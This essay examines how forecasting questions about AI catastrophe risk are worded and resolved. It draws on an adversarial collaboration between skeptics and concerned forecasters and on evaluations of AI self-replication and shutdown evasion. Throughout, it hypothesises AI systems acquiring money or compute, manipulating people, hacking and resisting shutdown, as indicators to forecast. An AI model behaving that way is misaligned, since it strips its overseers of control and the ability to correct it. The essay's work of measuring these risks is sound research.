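A threshold excludes trivial cases. Few people would change their minds about catastrophe because an AI agent signed up for a free email account. But if the threshold is $1 billion, the world may be in serious trouble before the answer is "yes", so a writer might settle on $100,000.

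An early resolution date gives people an answer while they can still use it, but a "no" in 2030 may only show that AI systems weren't yet capable enough to try. A "no" in 2050 would be stronger evidence but would come 20 years later.

The developer would make a well-informed judge, but has a motive to play the incident down. A panel could weigh evidence from several sources, as long as both sides trust its members.

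The borderline cases are harder. The AI might take the money only in a simulated test, or a user might have given it vague instructions that could be read as permission. With those cases settled, the question might be:

> By the end of 2035, will an AI system take control of money or computers worth at least $100,000 without permission from its developers or users? Simulated tests don't count. Vague instructions count as permission. Five judges decide by majority. Each side chooses two, and both sides must accept the fifth.

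McCaslin and colleagues made different choices. One of the people they interviewed had suggested watching for "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". In the finished question, the answer is "yes" if by 2050 developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own, voluntarily or because a regulator forces them to, after it has shown power-seeking behavior. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Any one of these behaviors is enough, and for each the AI must act "autonomously":

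- obtaining a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons
- spreading itself, or getting around attempts to restrict it
- hacking

Making the developers' reaction part of the event helps exclude trivial incidents, because a company is unlikely to destroy a valuable product over one. But it also makes the answer depend on the developers, not just the AI. The answer is "no" if an AI seeks power and nobody notices, or if its developers notice and keep it running because it makes money. People who worry about AI risk probably fear those cases most.

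The rule also lets in some harmless cases, because it requires the shutdown to come after the behavior but doesn't require the behavior to have caused it. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to run a small business, the agent opens a bank account, and a year later the developer replaces the model with a newer one. Whether that counts depends on the meaning of "autonomously", which the rules don't define. The $5 million threshold wouldn't exclude much either. McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, cost $35 million to train in 2017.

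A writer can make the rule narrower or broader, but will usually trade one kind of mistake for the other:

| Rule | What it misses | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes weapons and resists being shut down | Nearly every early sign | Very little |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power | Cases that developers don't notice or choose to tolerate | Routine retirement of a model that once opened an account |
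| Any published test in which an AI tries to gain resources | Behavior that nobody tests for | Tests set up to produce the behavior |

Joining conditions with "and" narrows a question, and joining them with "or" broadens it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using "and" to combine several weak signs into a stronger one, and "or" when a strong sign would cover too few of the relevant scenarios.

Their question writers used a template that had them think of cases where the answer would wrongly be "yes" or "no". This is a good habit, but the writers also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions from the original ideas, making the outcomes less predictable to raise the questions' value of information. One interviewee imagined the heads of safety teams at leading AI organizations putting a 95% chance on extinction if someone trained AGI with existing techniques. The finished question requires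 only a median above 50%, which would still be alarming but is a much weaker sign.

### A "yes" that satisfies only the letter of the rule

The question on "administrative disempowerment" began with an interviewee's idea of a warning in which "lots of people are locked out of control of their own destiny". In this scenario, AI puts people on something like a blacklist, which does significant harm, and society responds inadequately. The answer to the finished question is "yes" if by 2030 AI systems in some country do any of these on a large enough scale: freeze people's assets, stop them from voting, restrict their movement, cut off their internet access, or bar them from certain housing or jobs. The rules don't require significant harm or an inadequate response.

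The internet condition is met if AI systems keep more than 10% of a country's population off some legal part of the internet for three months. If social media companies decided to exclude children and used AI to estimate users' ages, the answer could be "yes" in any country where children make up more than a tenth of the population, although hardly anyone would see this as a step toward extinction.

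The writers tried to prevent this by comparing their thresholds with existing restrictions. About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction, so they set the threshold for voting at 5%. The threshold for frozen assets, 1% of a country's population for at least a year, is less reassuring. The writers note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. That is more than 1% of the British population, though some people have several accounts and many of the freezes may have been short. If banks hand this work to AI, the answer could become "yes" with little change in how they treat customers.

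### A "no" after the event has happened

Another interviewee suggested that AI might double the rate of economic growth by 2030. The answer to the question based on this suggestion is "yes" only if the US or EU economy grows by more than 15% in a year and software and information services exceed 15% of US output, up from about 3% in 2020. Rich economies usually grow by 2% or 3% a year, so the answer would still be "no" if AI doubled or even tripled that rate.

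The 2023 study's question about METR, on whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild", has a similar problem. The answer is "no" even when AI systems have all three abilities, if nobody runs the tests or if a group runs them and keeps the results private.

One reader of the study found the third ability ambiguous. It could mean only that an AI can pay for copies of itself on several cloud services, so that when someone shuts one down, the others start a replacement. It could also mean that an AI can break into secure private computing clusters and run there without any central point of control, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than the other two abilities. If the judges choose the harder reading, the answer would be "no" even if AI systems were paying for their own backups all over the internet.

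Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median forecast for a "yes" was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Some of that gap might come from people reading the third ability differently. Even a clear "yes" would not settle the crux about power-seeking, because it would show that AI systems can evade shutdown but not that they tend to try.

### The same "yes" in different worlds

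Two people can read a question's resolution rule the same way and still imagine different events satisfying it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. A person who expects AI to be dangerous might picture a system defying powerful governments, while a skeptic might expect almost any "yes" to come from a harmless technicality. A "yes" would then make the first person much more worried but not the second, even if both would react the same way to the same incident.

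This may have happened with administrative disempowerment. The superforecaster behind most of the question's high rating thought a "yes" very unlikely but extremely alarming. The other seven gave it an 18% chance on average, and a "yes" would have barely changed their average estimate. Three wouldn't have moved at all, and one would have become less worried. Perhaps the first person pictured a police state run by AI and the others pictured overly strict fraud filters. McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the extreme answer was a typing error and concluded that it was probably genuine, but the numbers alone can't show what anyone had in mind.

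The experts' top question, whether there will still be no capable and aligned AI system by 2070, combines two very different cases. The answer is "yes" if every capable system is misaligned, but also if nobody has built a capable system. On average, a "yes" would have multiplied the concerned experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a "yes" as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind. It would have been better to ask first whether capable systems will exist and then, if they do, whether any of them will be aligned.

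### A cause or a sign of other changes

When forecasters suppose that an event happens, they can read the supposition causally or evidentially. On the causal reading, they change only that event and ask what it would lead to. On the evidential reading, they also ask what else is probably true if it happened. Forecasters can reach opposite conclusions depending on which reading they use.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI incident in the next few years. The government is 80% likely to pass strict AI rules if an incident happens and 10% likely if none does. The rules halve the risk of catastrophe in either case.

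| | Rules pass | Rules don't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after an incident | 15% | 30% |
| Risk without an incident | 2.5% | 5% |
| Evidential forecast | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Causal forecast | 5% | 10% |

Most of the worlds in which the rules pass are ones where something has gone wrong. The evidential forecast for those worlds is therefore:

(0.2 × 0.8 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.1 × 2.5%) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 10.8%

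For the causal forecast, we suppose the rules pass whether or not there is an incident, which gives 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Someone who saw only the evidential forecasts might conclude that the rules are harmful.

In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median credence in catastrophe was 18% if proposed AI regulation passed and 28% if it didn't. The difference doesn't show how effective they thought the regulation would be. They may have thought it would work, or that a government willing to pass it would also handle other problems well. Or they may have believed both and also expected an alarming incident before it passed.

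Deadly accidents are even more ambiguous. The participants considered two AI incidents by 2030, the second killing more people than the first. When they had about ten minutes to answer, the concerned group's median credence in catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. When they had about an hour and a more carefully worded question, the median was 17%. If the incidents didn't happen, the median was about 23% in both versions. People may have thought first of the danger that such incidents would reveal and only later of how governments would respond, though the change in wording could also explain some of the difference.

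An event can also be reassuring because it rules out a bad outcome. One concerned participant said a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate, because humanity would have survived a year with AGI.

### Remedies and what they cost

Asking several questions about one crux limits the damage from a badly worded one. The 2023 study had at least four questions related to power-seeking. One asked whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in different domains. Another asked whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other outside experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation. Neither answer would have changed the median person's estimate in either group. Anyone who asked only those two questions might have concluded that instrumental convergence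 wasn't a crux, although both groups had identified it as important.

The other two did better. They were the METR question and a version of the shutdown question with a 2030 deadline and a $10 million development cost. On the shutdown question, the concerned group's median credence was 30% after a "yes" and 18% after a "no". But each extra question takes time to write and forecast, and may add little if its answer overlaps with the others.

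A panel of experts can refuse to resolve a question "yes" when an event meets only the letter of the rule, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event. A concerned participant with the alias Wesley wanted to know who would judge the demonstrations of instrumental convergence, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless" without an answer. For the question of whether there would be a convincing theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned side was to choose the whole panel. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts may mostly reflect how much people trusted those experts to be right about the risk. Both sides should have a say in choosing the judges, and a question that runs until 2050 also needs a plan for replacing them.

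An interviewer can check whether people are picturing the same scenario by asking each side, before the answer is known, to describe the most likely way the question could resolve "yes" and what that would show. If one person describes fraud filters and another describes a police state, the question writer can split the question in two. This takes little effort compared with arguing about the result years later, but each new question is less likely to resolve "yes" than the original, and the number of forecasts doubles.

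Confusion between causes and signs is easier to prevent. The writer could ask people to suppose that legislators pass the rules as part of a deal over an unrelated bill, and that everything else about AI is as they now expect. Nobody can check this forecast by waiting, because actual rules will pass for reasons connected to AI. Someone who wants to know which warning signs to watch for needs the evidential reading, which treats the event as a sign rather than a cause. McCaslin and colleagues allowed either kind of link and didn't ask their interviewees which they meant. That was reasonable for finding informative questions, but it makes the answers a poor guide to policy.

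### Questions written by language models

Writing and checking questions by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that search the web. Some agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and forecasts of company revenue, and others checked whether each question was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

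An expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand to measure the errors. Three had no valid answer, one of them only because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need to be cancelled (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Expert forecasters who rated a separate sample of 149 questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

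AI agents also decided the answers, with an estimated error rate of 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). They had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, because they tended to treat a lack of search results as proof. This would be a serious weakness for questions about AI risk, because if a developer quietly disabled a system that had sought power, a search might find nothing.

These error rates are low, but they measure only whether a question has a clear answer and whether the system gets it right. None of the checks tested whether the answer would bear on a larger claim. The questions were mostly about news and policy, and Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions for later work.

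One of their experiments comes closer to testing proxy validity. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions meant to help answer the main one. When a model was given research and forecasts on these, its Brier score, a measure of error, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of that improvement may come from the additional research, and the main questions were due within months, so the result is weak evidence that models can find good proxies for a catastrophe decades away.

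A second project, *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026), covers subjects closer to AI risk. It builds on the same platform to turn research papers into questions, including papers on AI governance and the automation of AI research. One agent critiques each question, and another looks for loopholes and extreme cases that would make the answer ambiguous. Usually, 60% to 80% of the questions that reach this stage pass, and the system revises or drops the rest. In the largest project, on cybersecurity, 75 drafts became three finished questions. Hillebrandt doesn't report how many of the finished questions are faulty.

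The agent that looks for loopholes could probably check proxy validity too if someone gave it the crux along with the question. It would need to describe two plausible worlds, one where the answer is "yes" but the crux is false and one where the answer is "no" but the crux is true. For the shutdown question, it should find the cases of the retired model with a bank account and the AI that nobody caught.

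## Checking questions against what has happened since

When events settle a forecasting question, researchers can check how accurate the forecasts were and whether the answer changed people's views on AI risk as much as those people had expected. So far, researchers have mostly checked accuracy.

### Short-run forecasts from 2022

The largest check uses a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about existential risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. Language models also did better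 than expected on three standard tests.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts as forecasters of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models drove all four, so the evidence is probably closer to what each outcome gives alone, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

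The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy over three years with their estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. This doesn't prove that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions can't separate skill from luck very well, and many were about other subjects, such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Using only the AI questions would leave very few outcomes, most driven by one trend. Someone could also predict every AI test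 score correctly and still be wrong about whether people can control the systems that achieve them.

### The 2023 study's questions in December 2026

Nearly all the questions from the 2023 study run until 2030, but events have already settled at least one. The table below covers five that participants answered in about ten minutes each. "Risk" means the median credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100. The last column gives the author's reading of the rules, not a ruling by the panels that were meant to judge the questions. "Not met" means not met yet.

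| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned, skeptics) | Concerned group's risk (if yes, if no) | Skeptics' risk (if yes, if no) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.75% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Met |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% | Disputed |
| US regulation requires testing before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% | Not met |
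| METR finds that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 40%, 1% | 20%, 12% | 0.25%, 0.15% | Not met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% | Not met |

**Mathematics.** Under the rule, an AI had to be "responsible" for solving the Collatz conjecture, any unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or any unsolved Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize). "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting the AI.

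OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal system that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours. Then on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list.

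A strict judge might hesitate to count the Riemann proof, because a person guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge did so and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes proof is a clearer case, although people have also argued about who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if some key ideas came from the pair, they had been using AI models for their own work, so "met" still seems right.

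Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the skeptics had given it twice the probability that the concerned group did. The skeptics therefore forecast AI progress better on this question, the reverse of the Olympiad result. But neither group had expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk much. The median skeptic's estimate would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no", and the concerned group's would be slightly lower after a "yes".

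**Coding.** Alpöge's proof also tests the question about code, because it is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. That is 1,700 times the required length. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found every step valid. But a checker rejects any faulty step, so an AI can keep trying until the proof passes. Nobody has a checker like that for an ordinary app, where a bug may be anything the user didn't want. The rule also requires the AI to succeed "reliably", and one success, however large, doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

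**Required testing.** American developers test their models before release and have voluntarily committed to doing so, but no federal regulation appears to require it for AI systems in general. The rule for resolving the question is one sentence long and doesn't say which systems it covers. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing medical devices that use AI before they went on sale, so a very literal judge could have answered "yes" on the day the participants made their forecasts.

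**Evidence of misalignment.** METR does not appear to have published a finding that current models have all three abilities. The answer could eventually depend on which version of the question is used. The ten-minute version counts only METR's own conclusion, while the one-hour version also accepts similar projects, and tests that closely simulate the real world. If a government institute reported all three abilities from a realistic simulation, the answer would be "yes" only in the one-hour version.

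**Forecasting.** The rule describes a contest on 100 questions, half with long records of past data and half without. Nobody seems to have run exactly that contest, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a similar one on Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = .935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. People still took the top four individual places, so no single bot has clearly passed the test, but this question could easily resolve "yes" well before 2030.

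It is too early to score the two groups on these results. A question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline passes. Nearly all early resolutions are therefore "yes", so scoring now would favor anyone who gave high probabilities to everything.

### Whether people moved as they had predicted

Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants whether the mathematical results changed their estimates. Someone could do this fairly easily, since the Forecasting Research Institute has published each person's conditional forecasts under an alias. They would need to ask soon after an event, because participants said how they would react to each event separately, and by 2030 their estimates would also reflect everything else that had happened.

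The 2023 study contains one small check of this kind. The concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to change their estimates little. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%.

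Rosenberg and colleagues think these changes seem inconsistent with the forecasts. They may be, but the participants had been asked about specific laws, and a broader shift in attitudes changed their minds. The group also expected a much larger effect when it spent an hour on a package of US policies than in the ten-minute forecasts. Still, at least one person's estimate had halved before the US government passed any of the laws in question, so a list of policy questions could easily have missed what was about to change this person's mind.

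Surveys that question the same people repeatedly could test this properly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a round held in August and September 2025, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within about a year.

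According to Williams, the panel's superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, even though Navier–Stokes had just been solved. The Riemann proof came before the year ended. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so this alone proves little. But superforecasters had also been too cautious about the Olympiad in 2022, which suggests that they may not adjust enough after a surprise. On the other hand, AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics, and people are more likely to remember the forecasts that this progress proved wrong.

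The panel has also forecast risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a round in which the experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. A single round can't show whether anyone has changed their mind, and these figures aren't comparable with the 2023 medians, which were for a different outcome and a later date. Finding out how the mathematical results affected views on risk would require asking the same people the same question again.

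### Changes of view about speed

The best-documented recent changes of view are about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his view largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

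Others who saw the same progress have longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate of November 27, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Some people who already expected rapid progress have hardly changed their forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had shortened only slightly, though they felt somewhat more confident in them.

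None of these is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a person can change their mind about speed without changing it much about risk. If someone thinks powerful AI is 90% likely by 2100 and would have a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, their overall estimate of the risk is about 20%. If the events of 2026 make them certain that powerful AI is coming, that estimate rises only to 22%. It would rise further if they also thought a faster arrival left less time to make AI safe.

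In 2023, both groups already gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, which may be why they expected so little from the mathematics question. Speed could matter more to the skeptics for another reason. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A skeptic who moved that date up to 2050 would lose one of the main reasons for a low estimate, that 2100 is too soon.

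The Riemann proof has already led to disagreement about what such results mean for risk. Williams quotes Yudkowsky, who called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but adds that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding.

One of the 2023 questions is whether the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, if surveyed again in 2030, would give a median risk estimate of at least 5%, up from 0.38%. That would bring them closer to Yudkowsky's view. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%.

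## Running an adversarial collaboration

The 2023 questions came out of an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's views, often under a neutral moderator. Scientists who work this way usually then collect the evidence together. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants couldn't, because most of the events they chose could happen as late as 2030.

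The institute wanted to test criticisms of its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had hardly changed each other's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues quote several critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the critics were right, a smaller group with more time, better advocates and only one subject should come closer to agreement.

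### Recruitment

The researchers drew the 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed either the research team or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, the researchers looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

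The most worried skeptics and the least worried concerned participants were closer together than the groups' medians suggest. Two skeptics started at 3% and 1.5%, and two concerned participants at 9% and 4%. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. The skeptics' own final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170.

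### Eight weeks of work

The project ran through April and May 2023. The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The skeptics also had preparatory reading, mainly a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of the skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any equivalent preparation on the skeptics' arguments for the concerned group.

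Most of the arguing took place on a private forum. Moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. This was much like double crux, but usually with a moderator asking follow-up questions. The team moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

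Participants and researchers suggested about 250 cruxes. Every two weeks, the team picked about 11, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend around ten minutes on each, for a total of 33 questions. The team then wrote four more questions with greater care and asked for about an hour's work on each. These covered METR's findings on dangerous abilities, a pair of increasingly destructive AI disasters, a package of US policies, and explosive economic growth by 2070.

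The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### What happened to the estimates

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one only corrected a typing error and one made no change.

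Each group had 11 people, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast, and one person's revision caused each median to change. The concerned group's middle participant went from 25% to 20% because people had taken AI risk more seriously that spring than the participant expected. Without that revision, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptics' median rose only because one skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The skeptics' average, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, and the concerned group's average fell by about five percentage points.

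The reasons people gave are more informative than either set of numbers. Three of the six concerned participants who moved cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI, which they could have read about in the news. The other three had these reasons:

- One went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions and quick forecasts drew attention to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. This participant now gave a 10% chance to a takeover of that kind, so the change was hardly a sign of optimism.
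- One went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record with other human species than expected.
- One went from 4% to 2.4% and gave no reason.

The skeptics' reasons for changing their estimates were just as mixed. The skeptic whose estimate rose most, from 0.4% to 1.1%, had started to worry about a period when AI systems are gaining control over people but aren't yet clearly superior. Another raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, then lowered it below its original level because regulation looked likely to hold back open-source AI. A third halved their estimate after working through Carlsmith's premises and getting an answer about a hundredth as large. A fourth doubled theirs "in light of most people being above me".

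At least one forecast changed partly because of definitions. A skeptic raised their forecast on realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or later. The skeptic then reversed part of that increase after working out that the economic threshold for a collapse implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

The exercise changed some minds, but in both directions and often only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues described this as "mild convergence" and subtitled their 2024 report *Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration*. In December 2025, a slightly different team published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle, *Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, fits the results better.

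### Whether each side understood the other

The two groups might have failed to converge because they misunderstood each other. To check this, the researchers ended with a survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers under headings and compared the skeptics' arguments for their own position with those the concerned group gave for it.

| Skeptics' arguments for low risk | Concerned group's version |
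|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction would need several things to go wrong, many of them unprecedented |
| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
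| There isn't enough evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | No matching heading |
| 2100 is too soon | No matching heading |

The first four match well. But the missing two concern AI's goals and how long it will take to become dangerous, both of which Rosenberg and colleagues name among the main sources of the disagreement. Individual concerned participants did touch on these topics. Quentin thought the skeptics' most helpful point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy, and Zoe noted that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to. Still, a list of the concerned group's most common answers would leave out a third of the skeptics' case.

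The skeptics did slightly better, reproducing five of the concerned group's six arguments, including the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. They missed the argument that survival requires many things to go right. They were also much more likely to credit the other side with an argument from caution, that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is improbable. Someone can accept that argument in full and still estimate the risk at 0.1%.

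This check rules out little beyond the crudest explanation, that the skeptics had never absorbed the case for AI risk. The researchers did the matching themselves, under broad headings, and they knew which side had written each answer. After two months on the same forum, anyone could write "killing everyone is hard" without understanding why people find it persuasive. The researchers never asked participants whether they felt understood, but some volunteered that the other side was misreading their arguments or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics.

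Rosenberg and colleagues seem unsure how strong their evidence is that poor engagement and misunderstanding aren't to blame for the disagreement. They call it "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. The first description seems right.

### The best shared question

The researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, which gave 121 pairs, and calculated how much the answer to each question should narrow each pair's disagreement. The METR question, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, was expected to narrow disagreement the most for 49 pairs. The runner-up, on whether an AI will write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked, ranked first for only seven.

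For the one-hour version, the pair with the median result was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators report the abilities by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, overall | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

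An alarming report would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. They come closer only if evaluators find nothing, when Yael relaxes a little. The two outcomes are weighted by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, about 22%, and Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.5 points, about 5% less than now. (They measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7.)

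Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the report you use. The expected gap is 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but stays at today's 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%, because Yael's possible future estimates must average out to the present one and Blake's hardly change. So Yael has no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer, at least in percentage points. The expected gap shrinks only if you give some weight to Blake's view that such a report is unlikely.

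Other pairs reacted differently, partly because people disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. James, a skeptic, thought the abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that finding them would lead people to strengthen safeguards. In the concerned group, Xander would have added ten points because dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because evaluators good enough to catch such behavior by 2030 would be a good sign.

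*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. It warns of a similar difficulty, that a test on which every theory can make a prediction may end up peripheral to what the theories are about. The METR question may have this fault, since the skeptics' doubts were largely about AI's goals rather than its capabilities.

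### What would move each side

The questions that mattered most to one group mostly didn't matter to the other. The table gives the median "percent of maximum", which is the share of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that they expect a question's answer to remove.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
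| A year-long declared war between major powers | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| A convincing theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The 2022 superforecasters' median estimate of the risk reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
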